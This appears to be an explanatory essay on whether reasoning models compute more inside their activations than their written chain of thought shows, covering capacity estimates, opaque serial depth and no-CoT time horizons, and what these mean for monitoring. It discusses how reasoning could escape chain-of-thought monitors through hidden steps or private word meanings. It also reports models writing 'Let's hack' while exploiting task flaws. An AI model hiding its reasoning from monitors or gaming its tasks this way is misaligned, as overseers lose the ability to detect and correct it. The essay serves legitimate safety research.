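# Whether reasoning models think in denser internal representations than their written reasoning shows, and what that means for monitoring it

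## What is a chain of thought, and what happens inside the model as it is written?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought (CoT), before it gives an answer. Developers train models to do this mostly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers read the steps because they look like a record of how the model reached its answer and sometimes contain a plan to do something it should not.

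How good a record the written steps are depends on how much the model computes without writing it down. Suppose Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot AI released in 2026, has to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It may begin with the line 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, the first step of Euclid's method. Kimi K3's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are free to download. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion of them, of which 104 billion are used to produce any one token. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, such as a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts one multiplication and one addition per active weight for each token. That makes about 208 billion operations per token, not counting those needed to look back over earlier text. If the line is ten tokens long, the model performs about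 two trillion operations to write it. Do those operations include reasoning that the line leaves out, and if so, what can people still learn by reading it?

### How one token comes about

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design. Kimi K3 differs from this design in places, but its dimensions give a sense of scale.

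The model has a fixed vocabulary, 160,000 tokens in K3, and for every entry it has learned a vector, which is simply a list of numbers (7,168 of them in K3). The text so far becomes a row of such vectors, one for each position. They then pass through a stack of layers, 93 in K3. Each layer computes two updates for each position and adds them to the vector already there. An attention block gathers information from that position and the ones before it, and a feed-forward block then works on the one position alone. Write x(i, l) for the vector at position i after layer l. Then:

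m = x(i, l−1) + attention[x(1, l−1), …, x(i, l−1)]

x(i, l) = m + feedforward[m]

These intermediate vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states.

After the top layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run of the network is called a forward pass.

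In the example, the text at some point reads "1071 = 2 × 462 +", and the next pass has to put most of the probability on 147. The schoolbook method is to double 462 to get 924 and subtract that from 1071. The line contains neither the 924 nor the subtraction, so the model worked out 147 inside the pass, by this method or another.

The model writes its reasoning and its answer by this same procedure. The programmer Ronacher (2026) points out in *What Is Reasoning* that reasoning is ordinary text between special marker tokens. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family, one marker opens an "analysis" channel and another opens a "final" channel, and software sends the two to different places. Text also partly controls how much gpt-oss reasons, because the model has been trained to follow a line in its instructions that sets the amount of reasoning to low or high.

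### What carries over from one token to the next

It is tempting to conclude that only the printed tokens survive from one pass to the next. Attention complicates this. Each attention block consists of several heads, and each head computes a key and a value from the vector at every position, plus a query from the current one. The head compares the query q(i) with each earlier key k(j) and uses the match to decide how much of the value v(j) to copy:

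weight(i, j) = softmax over j ≤ i of [q(i) · k(j) / √d], where d is the length of the key

output(i) = sum over j ≤ i of weight(i, j) × v(j)

Keys and values for earlier positions do not change as the text grows, so the software keeps them in memory instead of recomputing them for each token. Epoch AI describes this store, the KV cache, as something every new token reads from and adds to. So if the layers above "462" have worked out something useful for later, a later position can pick it up directly, even though no word for it appears in the text. In Kimi K3, only 24 of the 93 layers keep a store that grows with the text. The rest use a variant in which each head maintains a matrix of fixed size, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* in the newsletter codepointer. These layers also carry information forward as numbers that readers of the text don't see.

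Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) stress in *State over Tokens* that the stored vectors hold nothing the model could not recompute from the tokens. If the cache is deleted, running the same text through the same weights produces the same vectors, so they cannot change independently of the text. This is only limited reassurance, because recomputing the vectors requires the model itself. A person with only the text cannot do it, and a person with the weights gets billions of numbers that still need interpreting.

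The other limit is that information moves only upward through the layers, because in the formula for x(i, l) each layer draws only on the layer below. Layer 61 and above can use what layer 60 computed at an earlier position, but layer 10 never can. A result can return to the bottom layer only by becoming a token. A chain of dependent steps that is too long for one pass through the layers must therefore go through the text at some point. Theorists have since made this limit precise.

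Levy and colleagues offer an analogy for this. A person stands in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds their memory resets to what it was when they entered, and in each interval they have time to read the board and add one word. They would write down interim results, would probably do several sums in their head before writing one, and might well use private abbreviations. An outsider could easily misread the board. A transformer is less constrained than this person in one respect, because at each step it can reuse its computations from all earlier positions, while the person would have to redo theirs within the ten seconds.

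They therefore see the reasoning tokens as the state of a computation, meaning whatever the next step needs. They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that extends the sequence needs every earlier entry, since 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1, but the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 doesn't explain how the program got 42. The program would also work just as well if it added ten to everything it wrote and subtracted ten from everything it read. A reader who took 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 at face value would then be wrong about every number. Both examples are constructed, so they show only what is possible. Only experiments can show how far real models skip steps or use words in a sense of their own.

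### From a prompting technique to a trained behaviour

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few examples before a question, each with its solution written out in steps. One test question asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the technique more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Models with well below 100 billion weights did not improve and tended to write steps that were fluent but made no sense.

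Wei and colleagues also tried to find out why writing out steps helped. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, or wrote the steps after the answer, it did about as well as with no steps. So in those models, the benefit depended on the content of the steps and on their coming before the answer. They called the chain "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" but added that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

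In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to use the technique. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning taught o1 to notice its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. o1's accuracy rose with the time it spent reasoning. Chains have since become long. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, says that one response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

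Most users never see that text. With o1, OpenAI decided to show a summary written by a model and keep the raw chain hidden. Its reasons included competitive advantage and monitoring. The company reasoned that the chain should not be trained to look acceptable if it is to reveal what the model is doing, and that a chain without such training may not be fit to show. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, no setting returns the raw chain of thought of a Claude model. A different model summarizes it, and the newest models return no reasoning text by default. Open-weight models are the exception. Kimi K3 returns its reasoning along with its answer, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the raw text from gpt-oss, which anyone can run.

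*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things an observer may have access to: the activations, the raw chain, a processed version of the chain, and the explanation given to the user. A summary can drop the hedging and backtracking that would have shown how unsure the model was, and it can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A finding about raw chains therefore may not hold for the summaries that most people read.

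### Faithfulness, legibility and monitorability

Suppose a manager asks a model which of two applicants to hire, and mentions in passing that one of them, Ana, is a cousin. The model recommends Ana because of that remark. Its chain of thought might be a polished, easy-to-follow comparison of experience and references that never mentions the family tie. Or it might read "cousin → A. cv B>A, w/e, A fine", which is close to gibberish but includes the reason for the recommendation.

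Legibility is how well a reader can understand the written reasoning. The scrap is mostly illegible, unlike the polished text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) grade legibility from 0 for gibberish to 4 for text that is easy to follow and in the language of the user's question. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the chain contains all the steps a person would need to reach the answer. A chain in a foreign language or a code can score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage.

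Faithfulness is how accurately the written reasoning reports what produced the answer. Under Li and colleagues' strict test, a step is faithful only if the model's activations encode its content and that encoding helps cause the output. Nobody can yet check this for a whole chain of thought. Emmons and colleagues note that measuring faithfulness directly would require a complete reading of the model's internal computation. Experimenters therefore use partial tests, such as planting a hint and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it.

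Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of the model's behaviour from its reasoning, its actions or both. It depends on who is observing and what they are looking for. A monitor looking for favouritism would flag the scrap but pass the polished text, unless it also had the two CVs and noticed that the weaker candidate had won. Monitoring can also fail when the text is faithful. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, a model attributed a security flaw to a mechanism that cannot occur, and three judge models accepted the analysis even though they had the code and the reference answer.

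### Why developers read the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, argues for monitoring models' chains of thought. The researchers propose automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious, so that developers can block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. They expect the reasoning to be candid because reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer. The reasoning may therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

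Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to think that a model's chain of thought can be monitored. The first, necessity, is that long chains of dependent steps have to go through the text, so a model must use its chain of thought as working memory for difficult tasks, which would presumably include a sophisticated cyberattack or an escape from its developer's servers. The architecture alone doesn't ensure that people can read this working memory, so they also rely on the model's early training on human writing, which leaves it inclined to use words the way people do. The second reason, propensity, is that models tend to write down what they intend even when they don't need to. Researchers have found phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in the chains of thought of models that were exploiting flaws in their tasks.

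Necessity is much sturdier than propensity, which is a habit that further training could remove. For instance, a penalty on long reasoning might teach a model to leave out important steps. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far comes from each. They also caution that necessity may put only the harmless part of the reasoning into the text and leave the incriminating part in the activations, and that some dangerous acts may take little reasoning. The more a model can work out in its activations, the fewer tasks will require it to write anything down.

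## What would it mean for a model's thinking to be more compressed than its text?

People who call a model's thinking "compressed" or "dense" can mean quite different things, and good evidence for one claim may be irrelevant to another. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy for AI safety researchers, grew out of conversations in which people talked past each other. Some meant long chains of vectors that never become text, while others meant an alien language made of ordinary tokens. There are at least five claims to separate, and finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 can illustrate them all. The full solution is 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21, so the answer is 21.

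### Five claims about compression

The weakest claim is that an activation vector can hold more information than a token. The vector from which the model produces 147 might also contain the 924 that it subtracted, a doubt about the method, and the topic of the conversation. Recovering more from a single vector than its token reveals supports this claim. The claim would be false if vectors never yielded anything beyond the token.

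A stronger claim is that one written token stands for several steps of reasoning. In the first line, 147 stands for a doubling and a subtraction. To show this, an experimenter would find 924, the result of the doubling, in the activations, replace it with another number, and see the written remainder change to match. It would count against the claim if the model recalled 147 from memory or got it some other way, or if it failed whenever it had to do two or three steps between one token and the next.

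Some steps may never appear in the text. While writing out Euclid's method, the model might also factor both numbers internally (1071 = 3 × 3 × 7 × 17 and 462 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11), notice that they share 3 × 7, and take its answer from there. The text would include 147, which is the result of other internal steps, but nothing from the factoring. If disturbing the factoring inside the model changed the final answer but not the written lines, that would be strong evidence that the answer depended on hidden steps. If the answer always followed the written lines, so that a planted error in the second line led to a wrong result, the hidden steps would have little or no effect on the answer.

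The words may also have a private meaning, as in the earlier example of a program that adds ten to every number it writes. One can test for this by rewording the chain without changing what it means to a human reader. If the model then does worse, the original wording carried something that readers missed. If the model does just as well, or an unrelated model can pick up the chain halfway and finish it, the words probably mean what they appear to mean. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) proves that a model needs a minimum number of tokens to reach a given accuracy, whatever meanings it assigns to them. This is because the tokens must carry enough information to pick out the right answer, and each can carry only a limited amount.

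Finally, the model might hold several candidate answers or next steps at once. Before writing the first line, it could be undecided between Euclid's method and factoring. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes writing a token as committing the model to one word and discarding whatever else the vector represented, such as a spread over several plausible next steps. Every language model has a spread of probabilities, which is only indecision. The more interesting claim is that the model carries more than one candidate forward and does further work on each. An experimenter could then read off both candidates later and change the outcome by deleting either. The claim fails if only one candidate still affects anything once the model has drawn a token.

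Merged steps and parallel candidates are easy to confuse. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) describes a way to measure both in models that reason in vectors. Each vector is matched to a fixed number of tokens from a written solution, then compared with the tokens it ranks highest. A vector that ranks several tokens from one solution highly has merged steps, while one that ranks tokens from different solutions highly may be holding parallel candidates.

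### The arithmetic of tokens and vectors

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, if both answers are equally likely. Picking one item out of M takes at most log2 M bits. For a model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, and vectors of 8,192 numbers that each take up 16 bits of memory, this gives:

token: log2(131,072) = 17 bits

vector: 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits

ratio: 131,072 / 17 ≈ 7,700

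(The vocabulary size matches the vector's number of bits only because the example uses round numbers.) Comparisons like this are common in arguments for letting models reason in vectors. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares about 15 bits per token with 40,960 bits per hidden state and reports a 2,700-fold "bandwidth gap".

Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, state the comparison more carefully. Let x be the question and R the reasoning that the task requires, treated as an idealized random quantity. A written chain C has N tokens from a vocabulary V. A latent chain L has T steps, each made of g vectors with d numbers, and each number carries B reliable bits. Then:

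I(R; C | x) ≤ H(C | x) ≤ N · log2 |V|

I(R; L | x) ≤ H(L | x) ≤ T · g · d · B

H is entropy, the average number of bits it takes to specify something, and I is mutual information, the number of bits about R that one can recover from the chain. Both lines are upper bounds on how much information could get through, and neither guarantees that any does.

The vector's ceiling depends heavily on B. Each number is stored in sixteen bits, but the last few may be rounding error that doesn't affect any later layer. Many of the numbers may also move together, so that some of them predict the rest. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which compresses the output of software tools into vectors, therefore counts only the "effective coordinates" and the distinguishable values of each. Suppose that 1,000 of the 8,192 numbers vary independently and each has four distinguishable values, or two bits. The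 vector then holds 2,000 bits, and the ratio falls from 7,700 to about 120. These figures are invented, but the original calculation doesn't rule them out. Chen and colleagues add that the vectors may fill up with noise, spurious correlations or representations that have drifted away from anything meaningful.

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of how much information a model's vectors carry in ordinary use. Cho and colleagues fed 262,144 texts to Llama 3.2-1B, a small open model, and collected its hidden states at positions from the 1st to the 1,024th token. They then trained a second network to rewrite each vector as a string of zeros and ones with as little entropy as possible. The estimated information grew with the amount of preceding text but levelled off at a fixed value in each layer,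 with higher values in deeper layers. They conclude that each layer has a limited bandwidth and that the model discards or distorts what exceeds it. Their estimate measures how much the vectors differ from text to text, and the model may not use all of that difference.

Perhaps the model loses little when it reduces a vector to a token. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* ("neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors) raises the possibility that tokens divide the space of vectors into the categories that matter, and that the rest is superfluous. Separate words may also make errors easier to correct than continuous values do. But it would be odd if symbols for the sounds people make were the best medium for a machine that can work with rich vectors, and we can't settle the question by arithmetic.

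### How much text fits in one vector?

Storage, unlike thought, can be measured directly. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one adjustable vector in front of a passage of text. They kept the model's weights fixed and tuned only the vector, until the model could predict every token of the passage from the vector and the tokens before it. A single vector was enough for Llama-3.1-8B to predict 1,568 tokens of a book with at least 99% accuracy, and for Llama-3.2-1B to predict 512.

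The number of tokens a vector can store depends on how predictable the text is. The 8B model could store only 792 tokens of random words, since it can guess much of a novel without the vector but almost none of a random list. Kuratov and colleagues therefore measured the limit by how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed. This was nearly constant, at about 4,900 bits for old books, 4,800 for fan fiction published after the model's release and 4,500 for random words. For the 1B model it was about 2,100 bits on books, or some 6% of the theoretical capacity of 32,768 bits.

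Text tokens also carry far less information than their 17-bit ceiling. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a stricter standard. The earlier test had supplied the correct preceding tokens at every step, which hid the fact that most errors fell on the first or second token. When the model had to continue from its own output, one such error ruined everything after it, and accuracy at 1,568 tokens dropped from 99.96% to 40%. *Progressive Cramming* instead lengthened the passage one token at a time and stopped when perfect recall was no longer possible. Llama-3.1-8B still reached 1,438 tokens on average, which carry about 4,400 bits of information, or roughly three bits per token. So although most of the vector's nominal capacity is unusable, one vector can still store over a thousand tokens of prose.

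These vectors are highly artificial, however, because an optimizer searched for each one over many steps with access to the finished text, while a reasoning model has to produce its activations in a single pass. Kuratov and colleagues note that when a trained network does the compressing, it typically fits no more than about ten tokens into each vector without loss.

The model also can't do much with a crammed vector except recite. Tarasov and colleagues placed one before the passage it encoded and asked Llama-3.1-8B to pick the right continuation from four options. Accuracy fell from 62% to 41% (guessing gives 25%), even though the model could still read the passage. On exam questions that required a generated answer, accuracy fell to nearly zero, whereas a random vector did almost no harm. When they stopped the first several layers from attending to the crammed vector, the model's normal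 ability came back and its recall disappeared. They conclude that the vector pushes the model to produce certain words without giving it information it can use flexibly.

How much a vector holds also depends on the network that reads it. When Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first layer and briefly retrained it, a vector could hold 119 tokens. With eight layers it could hold 625, and with all 36 it could hold 774. Most of the other models showed the same trend, although SmolLM2-1.7B did better with eight layers than with its full 24. The same is true of text. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), the facts a model had to remember would in theory fit into 7 to 17 tokens, but this minimum ignores the redundancy a model may need to read them back reliably.

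Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, had models produce a whole passage in one forward pass, so they could not build on their own output. The input was one tuned vector followed by hundreds of copies of another. Llama-3.1-8B correctly reproduced up to 724 tokens of a book. For natural text, letting the model generate one token at a time and read its own output roughly doubled the information it could extract, so part of what a vector "contains" is available only to a model that also writes.

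### Why capacity is not computation

The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 can only be 21, so the answer adds no information to the question in the technical sense. Its entropy given the question is zero, but finding it still takes computation. Similarly, the activations of an ordinary reasoning model add nothing to the weights and the text except the results of computation already done. A count of bits doesn't measure that computation, so we can't use it to determine how much thinking a vector represents.

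A token's entropy also doesn't measure how much thinking went into it. According to *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), only a minority of the tokens in a chain of thought have high entropy, meaning that the model could easily have chosen another. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) finds that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy. But a low-entropy token can still take computation to produce. Once a capable model has worked out that a sum comes to 147, it is almost certain that 147 comes next, so that token has close to zero entropy. High entropy is ambiguous too, because a chain mixes choices of phrasing, direction and content, and a single entropy figure lumps them together. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) illustrates this with the sentence "Wait,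 let me reconsider: the total is 12".

Giving a model spare capacity doesn't mean it will use it for reasoning, either. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, extra vectors to use between a mathematics question and its answer, and trained it only on whether the answer was right. It did no better than the same model without them. Most of the training signal reached the first vector, and the later ones contributed little.

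Text may carry less information than a vector at each step and still hold more over a whole solution, because a chain of reasoning can grow as long as the problem requires, while a vector's size is fixed. At 17 bits each, 7,711 tokens exceed the nominal capacity of the 8,192-number vector, and reasoning models can write tens of thousands. Going by measured capacity instead, a 20,000-token chain would need about 14 crammed Llama-3.1-8B vectors if its text were as unpredictable as a novel.

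### Is the reasoning in the vectors or in the text?

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026), a position paper, compares three explanations for why models do better when they think before answering. Its question is what carries the reasoning, not how much capacity is available. Under the latent account (H1), the reasoning happens mainly in a path through hidden states, and the text is a partial report that sometimes feeds back into it. Under the text account (H2), the written chain is itself the reasoning. Under the compute account (H0), the improvement comes from the extra steps of computation, whatever form they take, and neither hidden states nor text has a special role.

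Wang favours the latent account as a default, for three reasons. Written reasoning is often incomplete or misleading about what produced the answer. Probes, small classifiers trained to read activations, can sometimes predict whether an answer will be right before the model has written it out. And experimenters have raised accuracy by adjusting a few internal features, without asking for written reasoning. The compute account also has good evidence, since on some tasks models keep much of the benefit of written steps when meaningless filler replaces them. But that account doesn't explain why particular internal states matter so much more than others.

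To test this, Wang compared methods that alter the text, methods that alter hidden states and methods that simply spend more computation, at equal estimated cost. Each account won somewhere:

| Task | Best method | Lead over the runner-up, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics (GSM8K-Platinum) | hidden states | 1.9 |
| Questions that required an explicit search plan (HotpotQA) | text | 2.3 |
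| Harder mathematics (MATH) | more computation | 3.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | no clear winner | 0.6 |

On the school problems, Wang also corrupted the text while preserving the relevant hidden states, and then did the reverse. Corrupting the hidden states reduced performance by 4.9 points more than corrupting the text. On the search-plan questions, corrupting the text did more damage, by 1.9 points.

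This is weaker support than the paper's title suggests. The leads are small and depend on how one weighs a unit of computation against an adjustment to a hidden state. The latent account fit the results best on school problems but not on the harder mathematics, which is closer to what people use reasoning models for. The comparison also favors hidden states, because a written token can affect the answer only through the activations it causes, so preserving those activations may preserve what the text had already contributed. Wang says repeated experiments using equal computation would overturn the default if changes to the text had more effect than changes to hidden states, or if extra computation alone recovered the gains. Even if Wang is right, the hidden reasoning need not be denser than the text, because reasoning could take place in the activations at one step per token.

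The best argument for the importance of the written reasoning is that some problems can't be solved without a lot of it. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) study a simplified transformer that can move only a limited amount of information while it produces one token. Wherever the input is split into a front and a back, the model must combine the two parts using a summary of the front, *a* bits long and prepared without knowledge of the back, plus *b* individual tokens that it looks up by attention. One task is to decide whether a string of *n* zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that if *a* and *b* stay fixed as the string grows, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to *n*.

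The proof shows that there are two inputs the model can't distinguish, even though their correct answers differ. There are more than 2^a possible front parts but only 2^a summaries, so at least two front parts share a summary. The construction pads both inputs with identical tokens that attract the model's attention. At every step the model has the same information in both cases, so it writes the same chain and gives the same answer. Only a longer chain avoids this error. Similar arguments apply to finding three numbers that sum to a multiple of a given number and to deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

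GPT-5.2 behaved much as the theory predicts. On all three tasks, its reasoning grew roughly in line with input size, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens. Performance fell sharply when the reasoning budget was too small. On such tasks the written reasoning is part of the computation, because the model needs it to combine information that it can't combine in a single pass.

The limits on a and b are an assumption about real transformers, which the experiments support but don't prove. The result also doesn't apply to every task. Checking whether a string contains an even number of ones is easy in the same simplified model, and following a chain of pointers takes tokens in proportion to the length of the chain rather than the whole input. The theorem concerns how fast the text must grow, not how much each token covers, so a model that handled fifty digits per token would satisfy it as well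 as one that handled a single digit.

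## How much can a model work out without writing anything down?

The number of layers limits how much work a model can fit between two tokens, because a result can return to the lower layers only as a token. Tomlinson and colleagues' theorem doesn't set this limit. Making a model wider lets it do more in parallel, but doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent steps it can complete in one pass.

### The ceiling on a single pass

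Suppose a transformer has to work out where five cups end up after a long list of shuffles, each of which rearranges all five. Applying 1,024 shuffles in order takes 1,024 steps. A quicker method combines neighboring shuffles in pairs, all at the same time, then combines the results in pairs again, and finishes in ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the list while the number of layers stays fixed, so if a widely believed conjecture about circuits holds, any given transformer that has to answer without writing anything down will fail beyond some length.

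A model can get past this limit by writing out intermediate steps. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2024) show that how much it gains depends on how many tokens it writes. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can track the cups, or anything else with a fixed number of possible states. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

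Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything a circuit of T logic gates can, using about T tokens to write out the gates' results one after another. They also trained small transformers on tasks such as combining shuffles and squaring a number repeatedly. Writing out the steps made the models much more accurate, especially those with few layers.

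Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, discuss the problem of choosing a series of actions when the outcome of each is partly random. If widely believed conjectures hold, no shallow circuit can solve this problem in general, so a network of limited depth should struggle to do much planning within one pass.

These results all concern inputs that grow without limit. They don't establish whether a particular 80-layer model can handle twenty shuffles, or whether training would ever produce the weights that the proofs construct.

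### Opaque serial depth

To get figures for actual models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, rewrite the network as a circuit of elementary operations. Each operation is an addition, a multiplication or something equally simple, and takes at most two inputs. Adding up n numbers then takes log2 n rounds, because the circuit has to add them in pairs. The depth of a computation f is the longest path through the shallowest circuit that performs it:

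Depth(f) = minimum over circuits C that compute f of [longest path from input to output in C]

The circuit also has to be a reasonable size. Otherwise a huge table listing the answer to every possible input would count, and it might be shallower than the network it replaced.

A toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output shows how to count depth. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), for a total of 4. The output does the same without applying the function, so it takes 3. The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

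The next step is to mark the points in the computation that people can read. Opaque serial depth is the largest depth that lies between them:

opaque serial depth = maximum over readable points u of Depth(computation of u from earlier readable points)

In an ordinary reasoning model, every token counts as readable, so the count of opaque steps restarts at each token. A response of 20,000 tokens therefore has no more opaque depth than its deepest single forward pass. For Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate at most 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion, both at the longest context the models accept. These are upper bounds because nobody can search all possible circuits for the shallowest one.

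Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a specific rule for what counts as readable. Tokens qualify if the model learned their meanings from human-made material in pretraining and no later design change turns them into a code for some other type of data. Redwood Research, the AI safety organization where they work, gives an approximation for a standard transformer:

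depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log2 width⌉ + ⌈log2 context length⌉ + 17)

Width is the number of entries in an activation vector, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from the sums that each layer has to compute, several across the width of the vectors and one across the context. For a model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 (2^13) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2^17):

80 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 80 × 86 = 6,880

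Doubling the number of layers would add 6,880 steps to this model, while doubling the width would add 320 and doubling the context 80. This is why depth has grown slowly even as models have become much larger. According to Redwood Research, no open-weight reasoning model has a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprising if a closed one had more than twice that. Redwood counts any function of two 32-bit numbers as one step, so its figures are lower than Google DeepMind's for the same network. Looping the layers or passing vectors from one reasoning step to the next would increase depth much faster.

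Kimi K3 has unusually high opaque depth for its number of layers. Most of its layers carry a fixed-size matrix forward, and layers of this general type can repeatedly pass a result from one token to the next without turning it into text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the bound on opaque depth in a network built from recurrent layers grows with the number of tokens, rather than only with its logarithm. Redwood Research considers this feature of Kimi K3 somewhat concerning.

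Most of the 6,880 steps in a pass are single additions or multiplications, too small to count as thoughts. Each layer takes 86 steps to look back over the text once and process the result once, so the model has about 80 such rounds per pass. It may need several rounds for one step that a person would recognize as reasoning.

The measure also depends on what counts as readable. Redwood Research's rule counts a chain of thought as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish, because the rule is meant to detect changes of architecture. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, gets a high depth because it runs long sequences of operations that each involve very little computation, which Redwood calls a flaw in the definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that real networks are often far less efficient than the best possible circuit. Even if a shallow circuit could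 in theory do the same job, a network that takes many more steps to reach the answer may still be doing sophisticated reasoning.

### Measuring no-CoT capability in human time

Two models with the same architecture have the same depth, even if one has learned to solve twice as many problems without writing anything down. The only way to find out how much a model can solve without writing is to make it answer immediately and count how often it is right.

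*Think Fast* (2026) combines many such tests into one number, the no-CoT time horizon. This is the time that skilled people need for tasks that the model solves half the time without written reasoning. The tasks range from school mathematics and chess puzzles to crosswords, programming and spotting sabotage in an AI agent's records. Most require an answer of a single token. The rest need longer output, such as a program, but the model still can't reason in writing first. Each task has an estimated human time t, and the method fits a curve for the chance of success:

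P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon, the value of t at which P is one half, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit gives equal weight to the questions within a benchmark, subtracts what a model would get by guessing, and allows for errors in the human times.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a horizon of 3.0 minutes by this method, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. *Think Fast* used the trend between 2019 and April 2026 to predict that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and to estimate that they would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

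OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra arrived within months of that forecast. In early September 2026 Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quoted the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* then ran Astra on 37 benchmarks from the *Think Fast* suite. The table gives the accuracy of both models on some of them, in percent:

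| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid puzzles that require inferring a rule (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 |
| Harder puzzles of the same type (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
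| KenKen, a number puzzle with arithmetic clues | 3 | 15 |

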